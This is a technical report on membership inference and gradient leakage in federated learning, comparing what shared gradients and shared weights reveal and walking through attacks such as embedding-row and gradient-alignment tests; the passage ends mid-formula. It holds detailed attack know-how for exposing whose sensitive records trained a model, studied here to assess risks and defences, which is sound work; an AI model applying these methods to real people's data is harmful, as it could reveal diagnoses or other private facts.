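# Gradient leakage in federated learning: what shared gradients and shared model weights reveal about membership

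## How federated training works and what membership inference means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without any of them handing it over. A central server sends the current model to the parties, called clients. Each client uses its own records to work out how the model should change and sends back only that change. The server then merges the changes into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data, but much of it is too private or too large to copy to a data centre.

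*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of federated training. In cross-device training, which Google's Gboard keyboard uses, the clients come from a population of a million devices or more. In cross-silo training, 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. A phone will probably join a given training task once, but a hospital can take part in every round, so its records can leave traces in many updates.

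The records stay where they are, but the messages sent during training depend on them. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less. The amount depends on the model. They note that in a simple bag-of-words text model, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Avent and colleagues state that plain federated learning provides no formal privacy guarantee.

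### One training round

A round starts when the server picks its clients. For phone models, these are typically 50 to 5,000 devices that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each device downloads a small training program and the current weights, the often millions of numbers that determine what a neural network outputs. It runs the program on its own records to compute an update. The server collects the updates, may drop stragglers, averages the rest and applies the average to the global model. Then it picks clients for the next round. According to Avent and colleagues, training a phone model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days in total.

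The two standard algorithms differ in what the client computes in the middle of the round, but both use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some set of records. Its gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Moving all the weights a small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

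In FedSGD, each client sends one gradient per round. Write $w_t$ for the global weights in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of records at client $k$, $n$ for the total over the clients taking part, and $F_k(w)$ for the average loss of weights $w$ on client $k$'s records. Client $k$ computes and sends

$$g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t),$$

and the server takes a step against the weighted average, with a small constant $\eta$, the learning rate, setting its size:

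$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k .$$

The weighted average equals the gradient on the participating clients' pooled records, so FedSGD takes the same step that ordinary gradient descent would take on those records.

McMahan and colleagues get from here to FedAvg by a small rearrangement. Let each client take the step itself, arriving at $w_t - \eta g_k$, and let the server average the resulting weights. The new global model comes out the same. But once a client is stepping on its own, it can take more than one step before it reports. In FedAvg, client $k$ starts from $w_t$, splits its records into batches of size $B$, and for each batch $b$ replaces its weights $w$ by $w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss on that batch. It goes through its whole dataset $E$ times, that is, for $E$ local epochs, and sends the weights $w^k_{t+1}$ it ends up with (or their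 difference from $w_t$). The server averages by dataset size:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

A client with 600 records, a batch size of 10 and five local epochs takes 300 steps between messages. If it instead makes one pass with all 600 records in a single batch, it takes one step, and FedAvg is equivalent to FedSGD.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate samples of handwritten digits. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets this condition because every client in a round starts from $w_t$.

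The extra local work was meant to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and take part in only a few rounds a day, and that computation on the device is a negligible burden, so they compared methods by the number of rounds needed. On handwritten digits spread evenly over 100 simulated clients, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg with 20 local epochs and batches of 10 needed 18. In a more realistic test, next-word prediction on posts by more than 500,000 authors, FedAvg reduced the number of rounds from 820 to 35.

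The saving is less dependable on non-IID data, where the clients' datasets follow different distributions. With most clients holding images of only two digits, FedSGD needed 483 rounds and the best FedAvg setting 173, but some FedAvg settings were slower than FedSGD, and one took 1,000 rounds. The experiments compared rounds and accuracy, not leakage. FedAvg shares weights instead of gradients to save bandwidth, so if weights do leak less, that is a side effect. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) still calls FedAvg the core algorithm of federated learning, whose uses now include healthcare and finance.

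### Membership as a game

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record, called the candidate record, was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the problem for models that an attacker can only query. Researchers now usually define it as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. The version in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) runs as follows.

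1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side of the coin, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on the other, a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set.
3. The attacker receives the record, and can query the model and draw further records from the population.
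4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The non-member comes from the same population as the members, so the attacker can't win by noticing that a record looks out of place. The attacker also gets the whole record, including its label, and only has to determine whether it was used in training. The game is defined for a finished model. In federated learning, the attacker may also have messages sent during training, and the question is how much those messages raise the chance of winning.

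In practice, an attack computes a score for the candidate record and classifies the record as a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the negative of the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss is some evidence of membership.

Revealing that someone's record was in a training set can seriously harm them when everyone in the set shares a sensitive trait. Take a model that doctors use to set doses for patients with a certain disease. As Shokri and colleagues observe, everyone in its training data has the disease, so learning that a person's record was used reveals the diagnosis. Suppose an employer has someone's blood values from a routine check-up, and those values are enough to identify the record. The employer could then use membership inference to learn that the person has the disease. Learning that someone's photo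 was used to train a general photo classifier would usually give the employer no useful information.

This harm is different from what someone can learn from a model about people in general. If a model reveals a link between a visible trait and a disease, anyone can apply that link to other people, including those who never gave their data, and no training method can prevent this without making the model useless. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) therefore counts as leakage only what an attacker can learn about the training records from a model and could not infer from other models trained on different data from the same distribution.

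Membership inference also has a good chance of succeeding against medical models. Shokri and colleagues reached over 70% accuracy on models of Texas hospital discharges using only queries. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), small cohorts increase the risk because models trained on few patients tend to memorise them. The attack also has legitimate uses, such as letting someone who has asked a company to delete a record check whether the model still shows traces of it.

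### Measuring an attack

This report uses two measures of an attack's success. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The TPR at low FPR is the share of members the attack finds (the true-positive rate) when the share of non-members it wrongly calls members (the false-positive rate) is fixed at a small value, such as 1% or 0.1%.

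They can disagree badly. Suppose a hospital trains on 1,000 patients, and an attacker tests those patients mixed with 1,000 other people. The attack recognises 20 of the patients for certain and gives them the highest scores of all. For everybody else its scores are random. A randomly chosen patient is one of the 20 in 2% of cases and then always outscores the non-member; otherwise it is a coin flip. The AUC is

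$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.51,$$

which looks like failure. Yet the attacker can name 20 patients without a single false accusation. At an FPR of 0.1%, which here means one wrongly accused person, the attack finds about 21 patients, and guessing would find one.

Carlini and colleagues argue the same point with an attack that identifies only 0.1% of the members. They report an AUC of about 0.51 for it, but the sum above gives 0.5005, which if anything strengthens their argument.

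An attack can also be right more often than chance overall but fail to identify members reliably. On a model that classifies small photographs, Carlini and colleagues found that the simple loss attack gave the right answer 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members at all. The attack was good at recognising images that had *not* been in the training data, but that information is rarely sensitive.

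Even an FPR of 1% can allow many errors. The game uses equal numbers of members and non-members, but a real attacker may be searching a city where most people are non-members. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are in the training data, an FPR of 1% means 990 false accusations, nearly one for each member. Many papers on federated learning, especially older ones, report plain accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. These results are evidence of leakage but don't by themselves establish that any one person is at risk.

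### Source inference and reconstruction

Source inference means working out which client holds a record already known to be in the training data. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose COVID-19. Membership reveals that a person had a test. The name of the hospital also reveals roughly where the person lives, which may expose them to discrimination if the region has many cases. In the paper's attack, the server computes the loss of every client's local model on the record and picks the client whose model has the smallest loss. When clients shared model weights, the attack identified the correct client up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

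Membership inference and source inference overlap a little in practice. If a server tests a candidate record against one client's update and gets a confident positive result, it has learned both that the record was used in training and which client held it. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by whether the question is about membership in the combined data of all clients or in a specific client's dataset.

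Reconstruction, also called gradient inversion, tries to recover the training records themselves from an update, without needing a candidate record. For example, the attacker may search for images whose gradient matches the one the client sent. This is the more alarming result, and it also establishes membership for any record it recovers. However, reconstructing an image requires much more information from the update than inferring whether a known image was in the batch. An update may still reveal membership when nobody can rebuild a recognisable image from it, so failed reconstruction is only weak evidence that membership is safe.

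### What each attacker sees

A message can leak information only to someone who can read it. The table lists the four usual positions such a reader can hold in federated training with no added protection.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees in each round | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | The global weights, and every participating client's own update | The records, and the steps a FedAvg client takes before it reports |
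| Fellow client | The global weights in the rounds it joins, and its own update | The individual updates of the other clients |
| Eavesdropper | Whatever crosses the connection it can read: global weights going out, one client's update coming back, or both | Traffic on all other connections |
| User of the finished model | Nothing during training; afterwards the model's answers, or its weights if the user has a copy | All updates and all earlier versions of the model |

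The server is in the best position to analyse what clients share. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol exactly and analyses everything it receives, so clients have no misbehaviour to detect. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the predominant threat model for language models trained in a federation. Such a server can still make an attack easier if it chooses the model. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a reconstruction attack on image models, the server never interferes with the clients' training, but it prescribes an architecture with trainable components that make the clients' images easier to recover.

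A client receives only averaged weights from the server, but it receives them over successive rounds. It can subtract one round's global weights from the next round's and remove its own contribution, which leaves the combined contribution of the other clients. If the federation has only two clients, this isolates the other client's contribution. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) notes that reconstruction from the averaged model gets much harder as the number of participants and the batch size grow.

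Nasr and colleagues compared how accurately the server and a fellow client could infer membership. On a standard image-recognition task in which clients sent their weights after every local epoch, the server correctly identified members and non-members 79.2% of the time, and a fellow client did so 72.2% of the time. The server's accuracy rose to 87.3% when it broke the protocol by cutting one client off from the others' updates.

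Eavesdroppers and users of the finished model are outsiders who take no part in the training. An eavesdropper who intercepts the connection between a client and the server can obtain the same update the server would get. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), for instance, assumes an attacker who intercepts a single client's update at a chosen round. A user of the finished model has far less information. In *SoK*, a review of membership attacks on tabular data, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) criticize federated research for largely ignoring this attacker.

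Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which changes the server's row of the table. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise, which limits what anyone can learn from any row. Many systems use neither. For them, choosing which message to send looks like the easiest protection to add, and common advice is to send weights, not gradients. In terms of the game, this means an honest-but-curious server should identify fewer members from the weights of FedAvg clients than from the gradients of FedSGD clients. It is unclear from this advice whether to compare single messages or whole training runs, and the difference matters because FedSGD may need thirty times as many rounds over a whole run.

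## When gradients and weights carry the same information

When a client takes a single plain gradient step on its data and then reports, its weights and its gradient carry the same information. The advice to send weights instead of gradients assumes that the two differ, so it doesn't apply in this case. FedSGD and FedAvg also coincide here, so any comparison of them has to start with this case.

### One plain gradient step

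After one plain step, client $k$ holds the weights $w^k_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_k$. The server knows $w_t$ because it sent them, and it normally knows the learning rate $\eta$ because it also sent the training program. If the client reports its new weights, the server can recover the gradient:

$$g_k = \frac{w_t - w^k_{t+1}}{\eta}.$$

If the client reports the gradient, the server can compute the client's updated model by taking the gradient step itself. Because the server can convert either message into the other exactly, any attack on one also works on the other. Each candidate record gets the same score either way, so the AUC is also the same, and sending weights instead of gradients gives the client no extra privacy in this situation.

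In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) checked the formula on a real training step. Their client held five private sketches and updated the last layer of an image classifier. The server computed a gradient from the change in the weights, and the mean squared difference between this gradient and the client's own was 0.0. A simple rule applied to the recovered gradient then identified four of the five classes the sketches belonged to, although the client had sent only weights.

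Hu and colleagues convert in the opposite direction, from gradients to weights. Their source-inference attack needs each client's model, but FedSGD clients don't send models, so the server computes each one by subtracting $\eta g_k$ from the global weights. A server can use the same models to test membership.

The conversion also works on averages. If every participating client takes one plain gradient step with the same learning rate, anyone who sees two consecutive global models and knows the rate can compute the gradient on the clients' pooled records.

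### What breaks the conversion

Most real clients take more than one plain step. Wang and Li (2025) note in *Hear No Evil* that single-step updates are rare in practical deployments, and *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) describes FedSGD as easier to attack but rarely used. Even Perifanis and Pavlidis used one plain step only in their privacy experiments; in their ordinary training run, clients trained for a full epoch with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser.

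Take several local steps first. Write $v_0 = w_t$ for the weights the client starts from, $v_1, \dots, v_T$ for its weights after each of $T$ local steps, and $b_\tau$ for the batch it uses at weights $v_\tau$. The server sees only $v_0$ and $v_T$, and the formula now yields a sum:

$$\frac{v_0 - v_T}{\eta} = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \nabla \ell(v_\tau; b_\tau).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the mean gradient along the client's path. This generally differs from the gradient at $v_0$, which a FedSGD client would have sent. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) point out in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* that the difference grows with the number of steps.

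They also measured how closely any single gradient can match the mean. Using a client's private photos and its complete path, they searched for the point whose gradient was closest in direction to the mean. The best match was about 13 degrees off after 100 steps and about 17 degrees off after 250. Those are good matches, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. A real attacker doesn't know the path and may do worse, although simulating several steps instead of one helps, as *Breaking the Privacy Promise* found for image reconstruction.

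Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, is often a weaker obstacle to recovering gradients from weights than it looks. If a client starts each round with no stored momentum and takes one step, momentum doesn't affect that step. If the client keeps its momentum between rounds but still takes one step per round, a server that has all the client's earlier updates can subtract their contribution. Momentum makes recovery harder when the server can't see the earlier steps.

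Adam removes more of the gradient information because it rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the first step the size cancels out, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Efficiency to Leakage* that the change is then roughly the learning rate times the sign of the gradient. Weights with gradients of 3 and 0.003 move about equally far, so the server recovers only the signs. After several steps, different sequences of gradients can lead to the same final weights, so the server can't even compute the mean gradient. Adam and its variant AdamW are the usual optimisers for adapting language models. Shi and colleagues got around the problem with a malicious server that plants specially built components in the model, which an honest-but-curious server would not do.

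An unknown learning rate matters much less. After one step of plain gradient descent, the server can still recover the gradient's direction but not its length. Attacks that compare only directions are unaffected, and other attacks can try a few common learning rates.

Rounding is usually a minor issue. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of 0.0001 changes a weight by 0.000001, or about eight of these spacings, so the server can recover the gradient to within about 6%. In the common 16-bit format, the spacing just above 1 is about 0.001, so rounding the new weight erases the change. The same format could have stored the gradient quite accurately, because numbers near zero are much closer together. Sending 16-bit weights therefore hides some gradient information, but only for weights that barely moved.

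These obstacles don't protect a client from attacks that use the weights directly. A server that can't recover the gradient still has the client's model and can measure the model's loss on a candidate record.

### An approximate gradient in practice

*A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* applies the formula to FedAvg weights even though the conditions for an exact result don't hold. In its setting, chip-inspection companies jointly train a model to pick out structures in microscope images. The experiment simulated two clients with 50 synthetic images each. In every round, each client trained for two local epochs in batches of ten, or ten steps in total, with a learning rate of 0.01. After 200 rounds, the attacker intercepted one client's weights, subtracted them from the global weights and divided the difference by an assumed learning rate of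 0.01.

The result is the sum of ten gradients from different points on the path, but the attacker treats it as one gradient. The attacker then uses a standard layout from a chip-design library as the label and searches for an image that would produce a matching gradient. The attacker runs this search twice, once with a layout from a chip's metal layer and once with one from its diffusion layer. If the recovered image closely resembles the layout, the attacker concludes that the client trained on that kind of layer.

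This gave an AUC of 0.89 when the client held metal layers and 0.98 when it held diffusion layers. Adding another term to the search raised the metal AUC to 0.975 but lowered the diffusion AUC to 0.92. An attacker who doesn't know which layer the client holds couldn't tell which setting to use, so the best figure for each layer is somewhat optimistic.

The assumed learning rate is also a weak point. The threat model treats the rate as private, but the experiment tested only a guess that matched the clients' actual rate. The paper suggests searching over common rates, which seems feasible because half of the matching score depends only on direction.

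The attack distinguishes one type of chip layer from another, even after ten hidden steps. This reveals a property of the client's whole dataset. It is not membership inference as the game defines it, because the game draws members and non-members from the same population. The result is valuable to someone who wants to copy a chip, but it is weaker evidence about individual records.

### A worked example with two records

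A model with a single weight illustrates how hidden steps affect membership inference. The model predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, with loss $(wx - y)^2/2$, so the gradient for one record $(x, y)$ is $(wx - y)x$. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The client holds the records $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the server tries to determine whether the second one was in the training data.

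At $w = 0$ the two records have gradients of $-2$ and $-4$. Their mean is $-3$, so one step moves the weight to 0.3. Without the second record, the gradient is $-2$ and the weight moves to 0.2.

The second step starts from these new weights. With both records, the gradients at 0.3 are $-1.7$ and $-2.8$, which average $-2.25$, so the weight moves to 0.525. With only the first record, the gradient at 0.2 is $-1.8$, so the weight moves to 0.38.

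| | Weight with the second record | Weight without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After two steps | 0.525 | 0.38 | 0.145 |

If a client takes two steps and sends only the final weight, the server does not see the intermediate value, 0.3 or 0.2. The gap that reveals membership is still 45% larger than after one step, because the second record changed the weight at both steps and the final weight includes both changes.

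If the server knows the first record and sees exact numbers, any gap lets it win the game every time. The size of the gap matters once the numbers are noisy. Suppose the client adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weight before sending it, and the server uses the noisy weight as its score. The AUC is then 0.76 after one step and 0.85 after two, so the two-step message leaks more at this noise level.

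A different source of uncertainty reverses the result. Suppose there is no noise, but the server knows only that the first record's $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A large weight could now mean that the second record was present or that the first record's $y$ was high. The second step almost doubles the effect of the unknown $y$ but increases the gap by less than half, so the AUC falls from 0.81 after one step to 0.76 after two.

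So even in a one-weight model, whether two hidden steps leak more than one visible step depends on what the attacker doesn't know.

### The argument in favour of weights

Now suppose the server receives the weights after both the first and second steps, while the first record's $y$ is still unknown. The second step is always 0.75 times as long as the first if both records are in the training data, and 0.9 times as long if only the first record is. As long as the first step isn't exactly zero, this ratio doesn't depend on $y$, so the server can tell the two cases apart with certainty, and the AUC rises from 0.76 to 1. A client that sends only the final weight hides this ratio.

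This is the sound core of the advice to send weights. On one fixed training path, the starting weights, the learning rate and the sequence of gradients determine the final weights. An attacker who has the whole sequence can compute the final weights and run any attack on them, so the best attack on the sequence is at least as good as the best attack on the final weights alone. Write $M$ for whether the candidate record was in the data, $g_0, \dots, g_{T-1}$ for the client's successive gradients, and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For known starting weights and a known plain-step learning rate,

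$$I(M; v_T) \le I(M; g_0, \dots, g_{T-1}).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on a message can add information about its source. With one step, the two sides are equal, as the conversion formula shows. If the client adds noise at every step, as in differentially private training, hiding the intermediate steps can also tighten the provable limit on leakage under some conditions.

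Phong and Phuong (2018) made an early version of the argument in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission*. In their system, participants take turns training one model and pass on its encrypted weights. They also asked what one honest participant would reveal if all the others colluded. The others would learn the weights before and after that participant's turn, but the difference gives only a sum of its gradients, weighted by learning rates that the participant may keep secret. They argue that recovering a record from this sum requires solving a system of non-linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which they expect to be hard.

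Phong and Phuong's count of equations is doubtful. For their experiment on breast-cancer data, they list 19 unknown records and five equations, one for each time the participant passes on its weights. But each equation holds separately for each of the network's 14,785 weights, which makes 73,925 equations between ordinary numbers. The 19 records have nine features each, or 171 numbers in total, plus their labels. A shortage of equations therefore does not protect these records, although many of the equations may be redundant, and a non-linear system can be hard to solve however many equations it has.

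Membership inference doesn't require solving the system, because the attacker already has the candidate record and only needs to learn whether it was in the training data. Phong and Phuong acknowledge that weights may still leak some information about that data. They advise participants not to send overfitted weights, which fit the participant's own records much better than new ones, because overfitting exposes participants to membership attacks.

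### Why the argument does not rank FedSGD and FedAvg

The inequality compares the final weights of a training path with all the steps on that path. It doesn't compare the final weights with a single gradient, and the worked example shows that either can leak more. It also doesn't generally apply to comparisons between FedSGD and FedAvg, because clients follow different paths under the two algorithms.

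With a single client that always uses all its records in one batch, FedSGD and FedAvg follow the same path. Two rounds of FedSGD reveal both steps, while one round of FedAvg with two local steps reveals only the end, so FedSGD leaks at least as much. With a second client, the paths can differ. Suppose the first client has the two records from the example, and the second has two records that already fit $w = 0$ perfectly, so its weight doesn't move in the first step. In FedSGD, the server averages 0.3 and 0 and sends out 0.15, and the first client computes its second gradient there, which is $-2.625$. In FedAvg, the first client continues from its own 0.3, and its second gradient is $-2.25$. With one weight and a quadratic loss, a server could still work out one gradient from the other. In a neural network, an attacker generally can't compute the FedAvg weights from the FedSGD gradients.

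The paths diverge much further over a full training run. In the digit experiment by McMahan and colleagues, FedSGD needed 626 rounds and the best FedAvg setting needed 18, with a tenth of the 100 clients taking part in each round. An average client therefore sent about 63 gradients under FedSGD and about two sets of weights under FedAvg. Each set of weights came from 1,200 local steps, so the FedAvg client took more than 2,000 steps in total, compared with 63 for the FedSGD client. However, the FedSGD client made more passes over its data, about 63 compared with about 36 under FedAvg.

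The two methods also produce models that fit the data to different degrees. FedSGD reached 99.22% accuracy on new digits after 1,200 rounds and had not improved after 6,000, while FedAvg reached 99.44% after 300. McMahan and colleagues conjecture that averaging models reduces overfitting, which would make the final FedAvg model a harder target for membership inference. However, an honest-but-curious server also sees each client's weights before they are averaged. In a related test with a smaller network, McMahan and colleagues found that a model began to overfit its local data after roughly 20 passes over 600 digits, the same amount of training each client does before reporting in the best FedAvg setting. A FedSGD client never trains that long on its own records between messages, but it sends many more messages.

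## How a shared gradient reveals that a record was used

A shared gradient is an average over a batch of records. If the batch holds $B$ records and $u_i$ is the gradient of the loss on record $i$ at the current weights $w_t$, the server receives

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} u_i .$$

The server knows $w_t$ and has the candidate record, so it can compute the candidate's gradient exactly. It then has to work out whether that gradient is one of the $B$ terms averaged in the shared gradient. If it also knew the other records, it could compute the average with and without the candidate and see which matched the shared gradient. It usually doesn't know them, so an attack needs some trace of a single record that is still detectable after averaging with unknown others.

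In strict FedSGD the batch is everything the client holds. Most experiments use much smaller batches, which makes the attacker's task easier.

### Words and places in the embedding layer

Models that take words as input usually start with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers per word. To process a text, the model uses only the rows for the words in it. Changing an unused row would not change the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero. The non-zero rows of a shared gradient therefore show which words were in the batch. The same applies to models that take places as input, with one row per place.

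Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, used this to build a membership attack. During training, the attacker records the set of words revealed by each gradient it sees. It then calls a candidate text a member if at least one of these sets contains all the text's words.

In the experiments, two parties trained a model together, and one was the attacker, so it could isolate the other's gradient. One model predicted the gender of Foursquare users from the places in New York they had recorded visiting in the app. Another predicted the scores of health-care reviews on Yelp. Training ran for 3,000 rounds. The attack found every member, because a member's words always appear in the gradient of its own batch. Its only errors were nonmembers wrongly identified as members, and these became more common as the batch size increased. The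 table gives the precision, the share of records identified as members that really were members.

| Batch size, location profiles | Precision | Batch size, reviews | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 32 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 64 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 128 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 256 | 0.66 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 512 | 0.62 |

If the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 0.99 means a false positive rate of about 1%, and 0.62 means about 61%. A larger batch covers more of the vocabulary, so it is more likely to contain all the words of a text that isn't in the batch. The risk also builds up over 3,000 batches, since a single match is enough to label a non-member as a member. Precision fell less for location profiles than for reviews, probably because the model distinguished 30,000 places and every user had visited at least ten, whereas reviews share many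 common words.

Clients can also send only part of the gradient. Melis and colleagues tested this against an attacker who tried to infer which region the writers of a batch of texts came from, but not against membership inference. The attacker's AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.84 when the parties shared 10% of the gradient rather than all of it. Against the word-list attack, leaving out entries could hide some of a member's words and make the strict test miss that member. An attacker could respond by accepting an incomplete match, but would then mistake more non-members for members.

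Many current systems no longer produce the signal these results depend on. Federations that adapt large language models often freeze the embedding layer and train a small set of other weights, so they share no gradient for that layer. Some language models use the same table both to read words and to score every possible next word. In those models every row gets a non-zero gradient at every step, so zeros no longer mark the absent words. Bai and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't work on models for images or numerical tables, which have no embedding layer.

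Sending weights instead of gradients doesn't necessarily remove the signal where it exists. After several plain gradient steps, the row of a word absent from the client's data is unchanged. But the server gets only one list of changed rows for all the batches together, which is about as informative as the gradient of one large batch. This would weaken the attack considerably. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, notes that the method assumes clients report after every small batch, not after a whole local epoch.

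### Alignment with the candidate's own gradient

In *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models*, Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023) found a signal that doesn't depend on an embedding layer. They observed that once a large image classifier generalises well, the gradients of different records behave like independent random vectors with no preferred direction. In a large model, such vectors are almost orthogonal (at right angles to each other). A non-member's gradient should therefore be almost orthogonal to the client's average gradient, while a member's should overlap with the average because it is part of it.

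The attacker only needs to see the traffic between the server and one client. The attacker computes the candidate record's gradient at $w_t$ and measures the cosine similarity between it and the shared gradient. The similarity is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal.

Suppose all $B$ gradients in the batch are orthogonal and have the same length $L$. The overlap between member $j$'s gradient and the average is $\langle u_j, g\rangle = L^2/B$, because every other term contributes nothing. The average itself has length $L/\sqrt{B}$. So

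$$\cos(u_j, g) = \frac{L^2/B}{L \cdot L/\sqrt{B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} .$$

A member's score is 0.1 for a batch of 100 and 0.01 for a batch of 10,000. A non-member scores close to zero, because the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.001 for a model with a million weights. A member in the batch of 10,000 therefore scores ten standard deviations above the average non-member. Members and non-members become hard to separate only when the batch size approaches the number of dimensions. With a million records and a million dimensions, the gap is one standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.76 and a TPR of about 9% at an FPR of 1%.

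If real gradients behaved like this, almost no client would have enough records to hide any one of them. Li and colleagues report that their attacks got stronger when they used a larger network of the same type. The formula predicts this, because a network with more weights has a gradient with more dimensions.

Membership is harder to detect from real gradients because they share directions. Every cat photo in a batch pushes the weights towards predicting "cat", so a cat photo that isn't in the batch will also align with the average. Suppose any two gradients, of members or non-members, have a cosine of 0.1 with each other. In a batch of 100, a member then has a cosine of 0.330 with the average and a non-member 0.303. The gap is 0.027, compared with 0.1 if the gradients were orthogonal.

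The bigger problem is that some records are more typical than others. An ordinary cat photo might have a cosine of 0.15 with each gradient in the batch, and an unusual one might have a cosine of 0.05. If neither is a member, their cosines with the batch's average gradient are about 0.45 and 0.15. That difference is eleven times the gap between members and non-members, so a simple threshold mostly separates typical records from unusual ones.

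A member's cosine with the average is also proportional to the length of its gradient. A record that the model already handles well has a short gradient, so it is hard to detect. If its gradient is a tenth as long as the others in a batch of 100, its cosine is about 0.01, the same as for an ordinary record in a batch of 10,000. A single shared gradient therefore most exposes the records that the model still gets wrong. This is nearly the reverse of the loss attack, which treats a low loss as evidence of membership.

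Li and colleagues' other attack uses subtraction. Take the sum of the gradients, $S = Bg$, and subtract the candidate's gradient $u$. If the gradients are orthogonal, removing a member makes the sum shorter, and subtracting a non-member makes it longer. In general,

$$\|S\|^2 - \|S - u\|^2 = 2\langle S, u\rangle - \|u\|^2 ,$$

which equals $\|u\|^2$ for a member and $-\|u\|^2$ for a non-member. The attacker calls the record a member if the result is positive.

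A threshold of zero needs no calibration, but it fails easily. The attacker must know the batch size to turn the average back into a sum. If it subtracts the candidate's gradient from the average instead, no member of a batch larger than two passes the test. Gradients that share a direction cause the opposite error, in which non-members pass. If all gradients have length $L$ and the candidate's has an average cosine $\rho$ with those in the batch, a non-member gives $(2B\rho - 1)L^2$. For a batch of 100, this is positive once $\rho$ exceeds 0.005, and the test then classifies every candidate as a member.

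How close real gradients are to orthogonal depends on the model. The evidence from Li and colleagues, reproduced in *The Federation Strikes Back*, comes from AlexNet, a 2012 image network, after 250 epochs of training. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) tested the cosine attack on four fine-tuned language models with batches of 16 texts. Orthogonal gradients would have given members a cosine of 0.25 and an AUC of nearly 1. The actual AUC was between 0.53 and 0.75 on the two smaller models, BERT-Base and GPT2-Large, and between 0.45 and 0.58 on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which is close to guessing. The paper attributes these results to strong correlation between the gradients of different texts.

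A server can partly correct for shared directions by using the other clients as a baseline, as *FedMIA* (2024) does. If the candidate can only be in the target client's data, the other clients' updates indicate how strongly a non-member would align, and the server checks whether the target's update stands out from them. *FedMIA* beat earlier attacks in its own tests of classification and generative models. In the 2026 comparison on language models, it scored 0.61 to 0.75 on BERT-Base but 0.49 to 0.56 on the two largest models.

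### The inputs to a linear layer

A gradient can reveal its records even when alignment is weak. An attacker can use the algebraic structure of a linear layer's gradient even when all the records look alike.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant, called the bias, to each output. Write $x$ for the input vector and $\delta_j$ for how fast the loss rises with output $j$. The gradient of the weights leading to output $j$ is $\delta_j x$, and the gradient of its bias is $\delta_j$. With a single input, dividing one by the other gives the attacker $x$ exactly. With several inputs the weight gradient is a mixture,

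$$\sum_i \delta_{ij}\, x_i ,$$

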